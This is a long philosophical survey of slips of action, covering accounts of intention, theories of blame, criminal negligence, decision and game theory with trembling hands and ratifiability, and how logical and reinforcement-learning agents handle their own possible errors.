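Felix (2020), in *Intellectualism about Knowledge How and Slips*, also holds that the agent's know-how guides a slip, even though she does something other than what she intended. Felix uses this to argue against the theory that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts.

The second premise is more controversial. Perhaps Mehserle believed, for a moment, that his Taser was on his right. Amaya objects that a belief can affect many actions, depending on what else a person believes and wants. Since Mehserle knew that the two weapons were on opposite sides, the false belief would have sent his hand to the *left* if he had decided to shoot. Slips do not have such varied effects. They repeat a practised routine when the person has the kind of aim for which they learned it. Slips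 also respond to information differently from beliefs. Learning that a routine is now wrong does not remove the habit, and reminding people in advance helps little compared with retraining them or adding a physical barrier.

Beliefs can be isolated too, however. People sometimes fail to connect things they believe, and a belief that lasts half a second has little time to affect anything else. Amaya accepts this but thinks people tend to revise such beliefs once they see the relevant information, whereas the habit behind a slip persists. This reply would be weaker if Köster is right that slips come from retrieving the wrong information, because something much like a belief would then have guided the driver. The choice between habit and momentary belief therefore depends partly on experiments that psychologists have only begun to do.

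Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argue that a habit cannot make an action intelligible, because habits have no content and so cannot stand in a logical relation to what a person does. Amaya compares habits to default rules. Someone with the habit of driving south to get home moves straight from intending to go home to driving south, unless a reason against it comes to mind. The habit is not a premise in her reasoning, but it makes the move intelligible because driving south used to get her home. It gives her a reason of sorts, though a bad one on the evening of the slip.

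### A defective exercise of the will

Philosophers inspired by Anscombe can reject the view that Amaya attacks. Frost treats the intention as a standard that applies to what a person does, and a mistake in performance as an event that fails to meet it. Frost argues that Davidson's analysis of the *Bismarck* case works because the officer did one thing perfectly well, sinking the ship in front of him, and thereby failed to do another. But a person who stubs her thumb on the telephone while trying to press a button may have done nothing perfectly well, in which case her mistake cannot be the unintended result of a smaller success.

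Frost explains mistakes in performance using the idea of a "fallible capacity", a power that people can exercise either perfectly or imperfectly. In acting, people exercise the capacity to do what they have in mind to do. An intentional action is a perfect exercise of this capacity, and a mistake in performance is an imperfect one. The mistake rules out success on that occasion and in that respect, but how far the failure extends depends on what the agent has in mind. The shopper who puts margarine in his basket has failed to pick up butter, and he cannot undo that, but the shopping trip can still succeed if he checks the basket before he pays. Similarly, the driver failed to take the right road at the junction, but she is still carrying out her attempt to get home when she turns the car round.

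Frost can argue that the driver's failure was an exercise of the same capacity that would have produced success, because nothing prevented her from exercising it. This may seem odd, since one could say that she was prevented, as we say of someone who cannot move because of sudden paralysis. But the driver would have gone the right way had she driven with more care, and adjusting one's care to the task is part of being skilled at it. Similarly, a cook who forgets to salt the soup could have consulted the recipe or paused to check. The failure lies in how the cook used the skill, which is a good reason for saying that the cook, and not some outside force, went wrong. Locating the failure there also explains why the driver's arrival was a mistake, which a theory that only identifies her as the agent does not do.

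### Guidance and idle movements

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the agent guides it while it is happening, not on what caused it beforehand, which he thought other philosophers had wrongly focused on. A spider walking across a table moves its own legs, but it would not be moving them if a boy were pulling them with strings. We can see this difference without crediting the spider with intentions.

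A person can guide a movement without constantly intervening in it. Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill and who is content with its speed and direction. She doesn't touch the controls, but she is guiding the car because she is ready and able to intervene. The woman driving to her old house did much more than this, since she kept to her lane and would have braked for a cyclist. On Frankfurt's view, her movements were her own whether or not they matched what she intended.

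It is hard to say when the agent is guiding a movement and when something inside her is doing it. Her pupils widen in the dark, and a mechanism controls how far they open, but she does not open them. A habit may have guided the car in much the same way on the evening of the slip. Frankfurt distinguishes guidance by the agent from guidance by a mechanism within her but does not explain the distinction in detail. A fair reply is that the driver could have taken the other road as soon as she noticed where she was, whereas noticing that her pupils have widened does not enable her to narrow them. Still, she was not ready to correct an error she had not noticed. She seems to have been guiding the car but to have stopped keeping track of the route.

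Brian O'Shaughnessy went further in *The Will* (1980), arguing that some acts have no intention behind them. A man may discover that he has been moving his tongue or tapping his foot. He had no purpose in doing so and was not aware of it, but the movement was not a twitch, and he can stop it. O'Shaughnessy called such acts "sub-intentional". A defender of Davidson can say that the man had a faint intention to move his tongue and paid no attention to it, but there is little reason to think so apart from the theory.

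If sub-intentional acts exist, the drive could still be the driver's own action even though she had no matching intention. Such acts are otherwise a poor model for slips, because an act like absent-minded foot-tapping has no aim that it could fail to achieve. Amaya contrasts Mehserle's movements with foot-tapping because Mehserle drew his weapon in order to subdue someone.

### A hidden purpose

All these accounts accept the driver's claim that she meant to go home. In *The Psychopathology of Everyday Life* (1901), Sigmund Freud argued that slips often express something the person has pushed out of mind. One of his examples was a president of the Austrian parliament who opened a sitting by declaring it closed. Freud suggested that the president expected nothing good from the sitting and wished it were already over. In lectures he gave during the First World War, Freud described such slips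 as compromises between a purpose the person acknowledges and another that disturbs it.

Amaya observes that what a person does in a slip would usually have been the right thing to do if she had intended something slightly different. The driver's route was right for someone going back to the old house, so it is easy to suppose that part of her wanted to go there. Amaya adds that Freud may have been ambivalent about reading slips this way, although scholars disagree about the relevant passages.

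If Freud were right about the driver, her journey would have departed from one of her purposes while carrying out another. We would then have to decide whether the hidden purpose was an intention or only a wish. A wish could make the wrong turn more likely even if no part of her was settled on going to the old house or looking for ways to get there.

Freud's usual evidence was what people said when he asked them to report whatever came to mind about the slip. In one case, a young man had left out the Latin word *aliquis* while quoting a line of Virgil, and his associations led through saints and blood to a fear that a woman was pregnant. Sebastiano Timpanaro, a scholar of ancient texts, objected in *The Freudian Slip* that someone with this worry could have reached it from any other word in the line. He also argued that people often drop unusual or dispensable words when they quote from memory.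 The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum added in 1984 that even if the associations uncover a real worry, they do not show that it caused the slip.

Better evidence would come from cases where habit and a hidden wish predict different behaviour. If habit explains the driver's slip, she should make it even if she was glad to leave the old house, and less often as the new route becomes familiar, however she feels about the new one. If a hidden wish explains it, her feelings should affect how often she slips even when practice is the same. A roadblock on the old route would also help to separate the two explanations. Habit alone would not get her round it, but if she really had a hidden intention to reach the old house, she should tend to find an unfamiliar detour. Psychological evidence favours habit in most cases, since the action that intrudes is usually one the person has practised more, and rarely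 a new one.

Michael Motley and Bernard Baars published an experiment in 1979 that supports a small part of Freud's claim. They had men read pairs of words quickly, in a procedure designed to make them swap the first sounds. Men who expected an electric shock were more likely to turn "shad bock" into "bad shock", and men tested by a provocatively dressed woman were more likely to turn "goxi furl" into "foxy girl". What is on a person's mind can therefore affect which slip occurs. But the men knew about the shock and could see the woman, and the experimenters had set up the conditions for a slip, so the result does not show that a slip carries out a hidden intention.

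### Where the verdicts differ

| Account | What makes the drive to the old house hers? | Did she turn at the junction intentionally? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson | She did it intentionally under some description | Yes, under a description such as "taking this road" |
| Amaya | She was carrying out her intention to go home, by habit | Yes, although her beliefs did not guide the turn |
| Frost | It was an imperfect exercise of her capacity to do what she had in mind | She was trying to get home, and the turn was a failure in that attempt |
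| Frankfurt and O'Shaughnessy | She was guiding the car, and movement can be hers without an intention | Perhaps, but the drive would be hers even if she did not |
| Freud | It expressed a purpose of her own | Perhaps, if the hidden purpose was an intention and not just a wish |

The drive is her own action on all five accounts, but they would differ if the details changed. If she had turned as idly as a man taps his foot, with no thought of going anywhere, the turn could still be her action on Frankfurt's and O'Shaughnessy's accounts. Davidson would need to find something she did intentionally, and Amaya could no longer say that she was carrying out an intention. If instead she had secretly longed to see the old house, only Freud's account would treat the longing as part of what made the drive hers.

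### Attributable but not blameworthy

The drive was the driver's own doing, but this does not settle whether her friend may blame her for the hour he spent waiting. If a colleague had secretly put a sedative in her coffee, she might still have driven to the old house, but it would be unfair to blame her. People can also be blameworthy for things that are not actions. Falling asleep is not an action, but a night guard who falls asleep on duty may be at fault because he stayed up all day.

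In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Gary Watson calls conduct "attributable" to a person when it expresses what she stands for or values. This requires more than that the conduct be her own action, so the driver's slip may be her action without being attributable to her in Watson's sense. Much of the dispute over blame concerns whether a slip must be attributable to her in this sense for her to be blamed for it.

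### Responsibility without awareness

Angela Smith argues that people are responsible for what reflects their judgements about what matters, even if they never chose it. In "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) she discusses forgetting a close friend's birthday. Nobody decides to forget, but what we notice and remember usually depends on what we care about, so the friend can reasonably feel hurt and ask for an explanation. Smith's account fits a man who forgets only the appointments he finds boring. It fits a typical slip less well, because habit and distraction also cause mistakes in matters people care about deeply. Smith can answer that what we remember only usually depends on what we care about, and that a person isn't open to this criticism for a lapse that reflects nothing about her judgements, but then her theory excuses most slips.

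George Sher's *Who Knew?* (2009) argues that people can be blameworthy for lapses that reveal no lack of concern. In his best-known example, a mother goes into a school on a hot day to collect her children, leaving the dog in the car. She expects to be quick, but has to deal with a muddle about somebody's misbehaviour and forgets the dog, which collapses from the heat. Sher thinks she is still responsible. On his account, a person can be responsible for an unwitting wrong if her failure to recognise it falls below a standard that applies to her and results from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her the person she is.

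The usual objection is that a person's makeup can cause a lapse without giving her any control over it. The traits that led the mother to forget may include her readiness to give troubled children her full attention, which is not a fault. Sher replies that holding people responsible only for what they were aware of would leave out most of the psychology that makes them who they are.

Neil Levy reaches the opposite conclusion in *Consciousness and Moral Responsibility* (2014). He argues that a person is directly responsible for an action only if she is aware of the facts that give it its moral significance. He reasons that consciousness makes information available to the rest of the mind. When a person is conscious of a fact, she can check a plan against all her values and goals, so what she then does expresses her as a whole. When she is not conscious of it, a habit can run without this check.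 Levy allows that she may be indirectly to blame because of an earlier choice she made knowingly, such as driving when she knew she was exhausted, but many slips involve no such choice.

Levy's view has the awkward result that an attentive person and a habitually careless one may both escape direct blame for the same lapse. He can reply that other responses are still available. The driver may still owe her friend an apology and a meal, and people can take steps to prevent further slips without holding that anyone deserved to suffer for this one.

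In "No Excuses" (2014), Amaya and John Doris question the assumption, common in this debate, that blame requires a moral defect in the agent and the absence of an excuse. They argue that people sometimes break moral norms through mistakes in performance, and that it often seems reasonable to hold them responsible even though we can trace the mistake neither to bad moral qualities nor to anything that would excuse it. The driver knew where she lived, had the skill to get there and was not under duress, so the familiar excuses do not apply. This argument is a serious problem for Smith's approach but a weaker objection to Levy, because he can accept that people find such blame reasonable and still think they are wrong.

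In "Vigilance and Control" (2020), Samuel Murray and Manuel Vargas argue that many unwitting omissions are failures of vigilance, the capacity to keep other commitments accessible while busy with something and to bring them to mind when they are needed. Vigilance is a form of self-control, and people can have it and fail to use it as they should. On this view, someone can be blamed for a lapse even if she bore no ill will and was unaware of the lapse at the time. Frost's cook, who could have built a check into the routine, failed in much this way. But nobody can be vigilant about everything. If a sensible way of using limited attention sometimes leads to slips, then a slip does not in itself show that someone was less vigilant than she ought to have been.

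### A forgotten child and a wrong dose

Suppose a father sets out to leave his baby at a nursery before work, which his wife usually does. The baby falls asleep in the back, he drives his ordinary route to the office, and the baby dies in the heat of the car. Like the driver's slip, this begins when he follows a well-practised route instead of an unfamiliar one. The drive to the office is the father's action. Leaving the baby in the car is harder to classify, because by then he may falsely believe that the baby is at the nursery. The slip has led to a mistake in judgement, which explains why nothing alarms him all day.

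Smith's theory gives little ground for blaming him, since his forgetting does not show that he cares too little about his daughter. Levy would not hold him directly responsible, because he was unaware of the one fact that mattered. Sher could hold him responsible if he fell below the standard for a parent and his own psychology explains why. On Amaya and Doris's view, his devotion to her does not by itself rule out blame. On Murray and Vargas's account, whether he is to blame depends on what vigilance required that morning. A change of routine and a silent passenger are reasons to take a precaution, such as leaving his briefcase beside the baby's seat, but a father who has never heard of such accidents has less reason to think of taking one.

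Suppose a hospital starts buying a drug in vials ten times as strong as before. A nurse has been briefed on the change, but while answering a colleague's question she draws up the volume she has used for years, and the patient receives ten times the intended dose. She knows the correct volume but draws up the old one out of habit, whereas misreading the label would have been a mistake in judgement. The theories give much the same verdicts as before, but it is easier to say what vigilance required of her than of the father, because checking doses is part of her job and she has been trained to do it.

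It is also easier to see what others could have done. The hospital could have bought vials of a different shape or arranged a second check. Amaya makes this point about Mehserle's employer, which warned officers about confusing the two weapons but did not let them train with the Taser while carrying their guns. It also gave out belts at random at the start of each shift, some with the weapons on opposite sides and some with both on the same side, so officers could not form a new habit that kept the weapons apart. The shooting is no less Mehserle's own action because of these facts, but part of the blame may belong to people who were not on the platform.

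### Intent and negligence in law

Criminal law treats whether someone acted and what was in his mind as separate questions. The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many US states have drawn on, requires a voluntary act for any crime. It excludes reflexes and convulsions but allows that the effort behind a voluntary movement may be "conscious or habitual". A driver who takes the wrong road out of habit has therefore acted.

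The code then distinguishes four levels of fault, according to whether a person causes a harm purposely, knowingly, recklessly or negligently. He is reckless if he consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligent if he should have been aware of such a risk and his failure to notice it was a gross departure from reasonable care. Someone who kills by a slip does not kill purposely or knowingly, and he is normally unaware of the risk, so he is at most negligent unless he knowingly took some earlier risk. Courts that apply the negligence standard can punish people who never noticed the danger, so they do not accept Levy's condition.

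At Mehserle's trial, the prosecution argued that the killing was intentional, and the defence argued that it was an accident resulting from his training. The jury convicted him of involuntary manslaughter, which does not require an intention to kill, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. As Amaya points out, neither description fits a slip. Mehserle did not mean to shoot Grant, but the shooting was still something he did rather than something that happened to him.

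It is much harder to decide whether a lapse is a *gross* departure from reasonable care. In "Fatal Distraction", a 2009 article for the *Washington Post*, Gene Weingarten reported that when parents had forgotten children in cars, US authorities brought charges in about 60 per cent of cases and treated the others as terrible accidents, although the facts were essentially the same.

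## What if the chosen action and the executed action differ?

Courts judge a lapse after it has happened, whereas theories of rational choice rank the options the driver has beforehand, while she is still in the car park. If she may end up at her old house whatever she decides, it is not obvious what those options are. Driving home might be one of them, or her option might only be deciding to drive home.

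### Acts or decisions

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, argues that a person's options are always decisions. He is concerned with what people ought to do given what they believe. Someone who gives a friend with a headache what she justifiably takes to be painkillers does what she ought to do in this sense, even if the pills are really rat poison. The standard theory tells people to maximise expected utility. To find the expected utility of an act *A*, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *O*ᵢ by its probability given *A*, and adds up the results:

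EU(*A*) = Σᵢ P(*O*ᵢ | *A*) × U(*O*ᵢ)

The formula works for any proposition. "Someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago" would score very highly, but nobody can now bring it about. Using the theory to give advice therefore requires a list of options.

In Hedden's main example, Jane is hiking and comes to a raging creek. She is able to ford it but seriously doubts she can. Suppose getting across is worth 10 to her, being swept away is worth −100, and walking upstream to an easier crossing is worth 6. If fording the creek is an option, its expected utility is 10, because fording it includes getting across. The probability of being swept away *given that she fords it* is zero, so the calculation omits the risk she is worried about. If the option is instead deciding to ford the creek, and she gives herself an 80 per cent chance of success, its expected utility is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100)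 = −12, and she should walk upstream.

Hedden sets three requirements for an option. A person must be able to take it, she must believe that she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires must have it too. To support the last requirement, he imagines a twin of Jane who has the same beliefs and desires but is too weak to ford the creek. If options were the actions a person is able to perform, Jane might be obliged to ford the creek and her twin to turn back, although neither could tell which one she was. Hedden thinks that only decisions meet all three requirements, because a person's beliefs and desires settle which decisions she can make. On Bratman's view, for instance, she can make any decision unless she believes it would be ineffective.

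Treating decisions rather than acts as options also helps with people who distrust themselves. Suppose a professor is invited to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, and worst to accept and never write it, which he believes is what would happen if he accepted. If acts are options, he ought to accept and write, since he is able to, and he also ought to decline. On Hedden's theory, his only options are the decisions he can make now, and given his belief, the best of these is to decline. He may still deserve criticism for being weak-willed. The driver could reason the same way about her habits and decide to go home with the navigation switched on. If she still slipped, nothing the theory evaluates would be at fault, because her decision was a good one.

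In the main objection, which uses a device of Harry Frankfurt's, a demon will strike a woman down if he detects that she is about to make a certain decision. She cannot make that decision, but someone with the same beliefs and desires and no demon can, so her state of mind does not determine what she is able to decide. Hedden replies that the demands of rationality do not apply to a person in this position. Critics answer that such a demon is possible for any person and any decision. They conclude that if options had to be both within our power and determined by our state of mind, nobody would ever have any. They therefore give up the second condition, which means that people may not always know what their options are.

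The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adds that Hedden is wrong to attribute the view that the creek example refutes to Richard Jeffrey and David Lewis. This seems right, at least about Jeffrey. In a passage that Hedden quotes, Jeffrey describes an option as something the agent can be sure is true if he wishes it to be. Jane can be sure of stepping into the water, though not of getting across. On Jeffrey's description, then, an option can be a bodily act, provided she cannot fail to perform it. Options would then be close to Amaya's basic actions, in which people cannot slip.

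### The trembling hand

The possibility of error also matters when people have to predict one another's actions. A combination of strategies, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player would gain by changing only their own. Consider a game in which one player chooses a row and the other a column. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

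| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

U and L form an equilibrium, but so do D and R. If the column player chooses R, the row player gets nothing from either row and has no reason to leave D. The same is true of the column player if the row player chooses D. The second equilibrium is strange, since the row player can never do worse with U than with D and might do better.

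The economist Reinhard Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the perfectness concept for equilibrium points in extensive games*, removed such equilibria by supposing that players' hands sometimes tremble. Weibull (2015), in *Lecture 4*, explains that the players know this about themselves, and that Selten thought of full rationality as the limit as their imperfections shrink towards zero. Suppose the column player chooses R but plays L by mistake with a small probability *ε*. U then gives the row player an expected payoff of *ε* × 1 + (1 − *ε*) × 0 = *ε*, while D still gives 0, so U is better however small *ε* is. L is better than R for the same reason, so D and R no longer form an equilibrium. U and L still do, because if the column player chooses L and makes the same rare mistake, U gives the row player 1 − *ε* and D gives 0.

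An equilibrium is "perfect" if some pattern of trembles, in which every action has at least a small chance of occurring, can shrink to zero while each player's strategy remains the best reply throughout. This can eliminate more than foolish outcomes. Dán (2025), in *Computational Game Theory*, has a larger example:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **M** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
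| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 2 | 2, 2 |

B and R form an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff of 2. But if the column player might play C by mistake, M is better than B for the row player, since it gives the same payoff against R and a higher one against C. By the same reasoning, the column player prefers C to R. Only M and C remain, so the possibility of even a very rare mistake reduces each player's payoff from 2 to 1.

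Selten's trembles are a mathematical device that can lead to any action, whereas human slips mostly lead to familiar ones. Roger Myerson's "proper" equilibrium, from 1978, is slightly more realistic because it requires more harmful mistakes to be much rarer than less harmful ones.

In games with several moves, Selten lets a player's hand tremble separately at each move, so she has to guard against her own later errors as well as other people's. She may then settle a matter early in case she makes a mistake later, even if waiting would have been at least as good had she been sure not to make one. Blume and Meier (2019) note in *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* that a perfect equilibrium of such a game can therefore include a strategy that is never better than some alternative and is sometimes worse. That cannot happen if players choose whole strategies once, at the start. In the rival "quasi-perfect"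 equilibrium, players allow for the later mistakes of others but not for their own.

### Error or evidence?

Suppose Ann and Ben take turns choosing whether to stop a game or pass. If Ann stops at once, she gets 1 and Ben gets 0. If she passes and Ben stops, she gets 0 and he gets 2. If they both pass, Ann chooses again. If she stops then, she gets 3 and Ben gets 1. If she passes again, she gets 2 and he gets 4.

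Ann and Ben can work out what to do by starting at the end. On her last turn Ann would rather have 3 than 2, so she would stop. Ben, expecting this, would rather have 2 than 1, so he would stop before her. Ann, expecting Ben to stop, should stop at once and take 1. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and longer games of this kind centipede games.

Suppose that Ann passes. If Ben thinks her hand slipped, he has no reason to expect another slip, so he should stop and take 2. But perhaps Ann does not reason as he assumed. Let *p* be the probability that she will pass again. Passing is then worth 4*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* to Ben, which is more than 2 if *p* is above one third. If Ann foresaw this reasoning, her pass was not a mistake, because it will let her take 3.

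One argument for treating the move as an error is that Ben may have begun with excellent reasons to think Ann rational, and one odd move need not outweigh them. In Selten's model, trembles at different moves are also independent, so a slip now does not make another more likely. *Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that explaining surprises this way is logically consistent but questions whether it is empirically plausible. *Grappling With the Centipede* lists several writers, including Binmore, Reny and Bicchieri, who object that irrational play may undermine other players' confidence that the person will be rational later. It still defends backward induction for a class of games that includes the centipede, where this reasoning implies that players should stop at every turn.

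The objection gets stronger as the surprises accumulate. Suppose Ann has passed five times in a longer game when she should have stopped. If slips are independent and happen 1 per cent of the time, the probability of five in a row is 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. If Ben initially thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that Ann was someone who always passes, he should now think this about ten thousand times as likely as a series of slips.

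An unexpected move can also be evidence of a plan. In *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, Man describes forward induction as the assumption that other players have chosen rationally and will go on doing so, even after a surprise. Suppose Ann can take 2 and leave, or stay for a game in which she and Ben each name a restaurant. If both name her favourite, she gets 3 and he gets 1. If both name his, the payoffs are reversed. If they name different restaurants, they get nothing. Ben expected Ann to leave, but she stays. By forward induction, she would have given up 2 only in the hope of getting 3, so he should name her favourite. If she stayed by mistake, he can't infer this and may as well name his own. The rules of the game don't favour either reading, so Ben needs to know how often people like Ann slip in this situation and whether staying is a likely slip.

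### Deciding and then doing something else

Jeffrey used the gap between deciding and doing to deal with Newcomb's problem. In the problem, a person may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would decide to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. He is right about 99 per cent of such decisions.

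*Evidential* decision theory, which Jeffrey had developed, evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that one will perform it. By this measure, taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, while taking both is worth only 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $11,000. *Causal* decision theory considers only what the act can bring about. The opaque box already contains the money or it doesn't, and either way taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. Jeffrey came to agree that she should take both, but he wanted to reach this conclusion without building causation into his theory.

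In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Richard Jeffrey proposed that people should make only ratifiable decisions. To test a decision, a person imagines having finally made it and asks whether carrying it out would then look at least as good as doing anything else. She has to treat deciding and doing as separate, because she is comparing acting on her decision with acting against it.

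| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| **Has decided on one** | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| **Has decided on both** | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In the first row, she decides to take one box, so it is 99 per cent likely that the million is there, even if her hand slips and she picks up both. She would therefore do better to take both boxes, so her decision to take one is not ratifiable. In the second row, she decides to take both boxes, and taking both is better, so that decision is ratifiable.

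This argument depends on what the predictor can predict accurately. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a slip need not break the connection between what a person does and what someone else has predicted or done. Suppose the predictor is right about 99 per cent of *executed actions*, including slips. Then a woman who decides on one box but picks up both will probably find the opaque one empty. Once she has decided on one box, taking it is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so the decision to take one box is now ratifiable. But the money was already in place. If taking both boxes was the better choice before, it is hard to see why the predictor's ability to foresee slips should make it worse.

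The test also gives no answer for someone who is certain she will do what she decides. She then assigns zero probability to deciding on one box and taking both, so the probability that the million is there *given* this combination is undefined. Jeffrey's test, like Selten's, can evaluate the alternative only if there is at least a slight chance of error.

Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, avoids this problem with a different definition. Let U(*B* | *A*) be the expected utility that *B* would have if the agent learned that she was going to do *A*. Then *A* is ratifiable if U(*A* | *A*) is at least as great as U(*B* | *A*) for every alternative *B*. The agent does not have to imagine a slip, but the definition requires a prior division between her acts and the facts they cannot influence, and Skyrms acknowledges that this division takes causal judgement. It is therefore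 doubtful that ratifiability lets an evidential theorist do without causation.

In some problems, no act is ratifiable. In Skyrms's example of a mean demon, the demon predicts which of two acts a person will choose and arranges a penalty for it, of 50 for act 1 or 100 for act 2. There is no penalty if the person does the other act. Someone who expects to do act 1 should therefore prefer act 2, and vice versa. Schwarz objects that rules based on ratifiability often yield no recommendation in the very cases philosophers introduced them to solve.

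In other problems, every act is ratifiable. Suppose a nice demon rewards a person for doing what he predicted, with 1 for act 1 and 2 for act 2. If she expects to do act 1, switching would get her nothing, so act 1 is ratifiable even though the reward for a correctly predicted act 2 is twice as large. One can add a rule that she should choose the best ratifiable act, but ratifiability does not itself imply this rule. Skyrms also uses this example to show that causal and evidential theory can still differ at the moment of action. When a person has settled on act 1 and is about to perform it, act 2 has a value of 0 in causal theory and 2 in evidential theory.

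Ellery Eells defended evidential theory in a related way, arguing that careful deliberation eventually removes any misleading connection between an act and facts it cannot affect. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* replies that even if deliberation does this, it may settle on the wrong act in cases where no act is best whatever the facts are, as one is in Newcomb's problem. Jeffrey himself came to doubt ratifiability and later argued that Newcomb's problem does not involve a genuine decision.

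### An act that seems to prove a fault

An agent that reasons about itself may treat its own action as evidence that something is wrong with it. *Troll Bridge* presents a puzzle about this, and Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. A computer program must decide whether to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10 and staying put is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge if the program crosses because its reasoning is inconsistent, and the explosion is worth −10. The program has access to its own code and crosses only if it can prove that crossing is better than staying.

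We might expect a program with consistent reasoning to cross. Instead, it proves that crossing would be a disaster. *Pitfalls with Proofs* puts the core of the argument in plain words, and with the last step filled in it goes as follows:

1. Suppose the program can prove that if it crosses, the bridge will blow up.
2. If it crosses anyway, it must also have proved that crossing pays, so its reasoning is inconsistent.
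3. In that case the troll blows up the bridge.
4. So if the program can prove that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.
5. The program can prove step 4. By a result in logic called Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself.
6. The program therefore proves that crossing leads to an explosion, and it stays where it is.

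The program has no independent evidence that crossing is unwise. It rejects crossing because crossing would show that the program is faulty, but crossing would show this only because the program rejects it. *Troll Bridge* compares this with a standard case in which a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who quits smoking to avoid evidence of the lesion does nothing about the lesion itself. A chess player would make a similar mistake if she saw that putting her queen in danger would force checkmate in four moves, but rejected the move because "only bad players put their queen in danger, so if I do it I must be a bad player, and I will bungle the rest."

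One defence of the program is that an observer who knew its code and saw it step onto the bridge would be right to infer a fault and expect an explosion. A program that acts only on proof, and cannot prove that its own reasoning is consistent, might never take this risk unless something had gone wrong. But a similar argument against crossing applies to programs that work with probabilities, and the defence fails for them because they can cross as a calculated risk. The observer's inference also starts from the fact that the program is crossing, whereas the program is still deciding whether to cross. Similarly, the driver should not refuse to take an unfamiliar turning merely because, if she took one, it would probably be by mistake.

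Löb's theorem causes wider difficulties for agents that must prove their actions meet some standard. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead sketches conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties over time.

### Learning at the edge of a cliff

Some agents learn from their actions without reasoning about themselves, and a detail of the learning rule determines whether their errors affect what they learn. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate this in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* with a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach the bottom right. The ten squares between them are a cliff. Each move earns a reward of −1, while stepping off the cliff earns −100 and returns the agent to the start. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves.

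The agent has to experiment to find out what works. Nine times in ten it makes the move it currently rates best, and otherwise it picks one of the four directions at random. It therefore has a 0.1 × 0.25 = 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off by accident on each of the ten squares along the edge. Ignoring its other random moves, it will fall on about 22 per cent of its trips along the edge.

The agent keeps an estimate Q(*s*, *a*) of the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each move it receives a reward *r*, finds itself in a new situation *s*′, and adjusts its estimate towards a target. Two well-known learning rules use different targets:

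- Q-learning: *r* + *γ* maxₐ′ Q(*s*′, *a*′)
- Sarsa: *r* + *γ* Q(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent in fact takes next

The number *γ* reduces the weight of later rewards, and here it is 1. Suppose the agent moves onto the first square above the cliff, 11 moves from the goal, and its present estimates are −11 for going right, −13 for going up or left and −113 for stepping off. Q-learning uses the best of these, so its target is −1 − 11 = −12. Sarsa's target varies with the next move, which is right 92.5 per cent of the time, up or left 5 per cent and down 2.5 per cent. On average it is

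−1 + 0.925 × (−11) + 0.05 × (−13) + 0.025 × (−113) = −14.65

Sarsa's estimate for the square is 2.65 points lower because of the chance of a misstep, and similar penalties apply all along the edge. Sarsa therefore learns a longer route further from the cliff, while Q-learning learns the short one and keeps falling off during training. Sarsa's route earns more as long as the agent keeps making random moves. If the designers eventually turn those moves off, the short route is best, and Sarsa will also learn it if they reduce the random moves gradually.

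### Virtual and empirical policies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study the general case, in which something comes between the policy and the action. They call the rule that the agent has learned, π(*a* | *s*), its virtual policy. The empirical policy gives the probability of each action that the agent in fact executes:

π̇(*a* | *s*) = P_A(*a* | π, *s*)

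Here P_A describes whatever modifies the agent's actions. If nothing does, the two policies are the same. In the cliff example, the virtual policy is to make the move with the highest estimate, and the empirical policy includes the random moves. A fault in a robot's motors can also make the two policies differ.

Suppose a robot can collect 2 points where it is or drive to a junction, where turning left earns 10 and turning right loses 10. At the junction, crossed wires make it turn right when the policy selects left, and left when the policy selects right. The robot's sensors record which way it in fact turned, so it correctly learns that turning left is good and turning right is bad. For this robot, Langlois and Everitt's results imply the following:

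| Learning method | Where does the robot go? | What does it select at the junction? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The junction | Left, and turns right | −10 |
| Virtual Sarsa | The junction | Left, and turns right | −10 |
| Empirical Sarsa | It stays where it is | It would select left | 2 |
| Direct reward maximisation | The junction | Right, and turns left | 10 |

Q-learning values the junction by the best turn available there, as if the robot could always make it. Langlois and Everitt prove that the policy it learns is the best one for a robot without the fault, provided that the robot keeps trying every action in every situation. Empirical Sarsa uses the next action the robot executes, so it learns that visits to the junction end badly and avoids it. But it does not learn to compensate once there, because it still selects the turn with the highest estimate. Methods that directly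 search for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, do learn to compensate, because they try out whole policies and keep those that score well.

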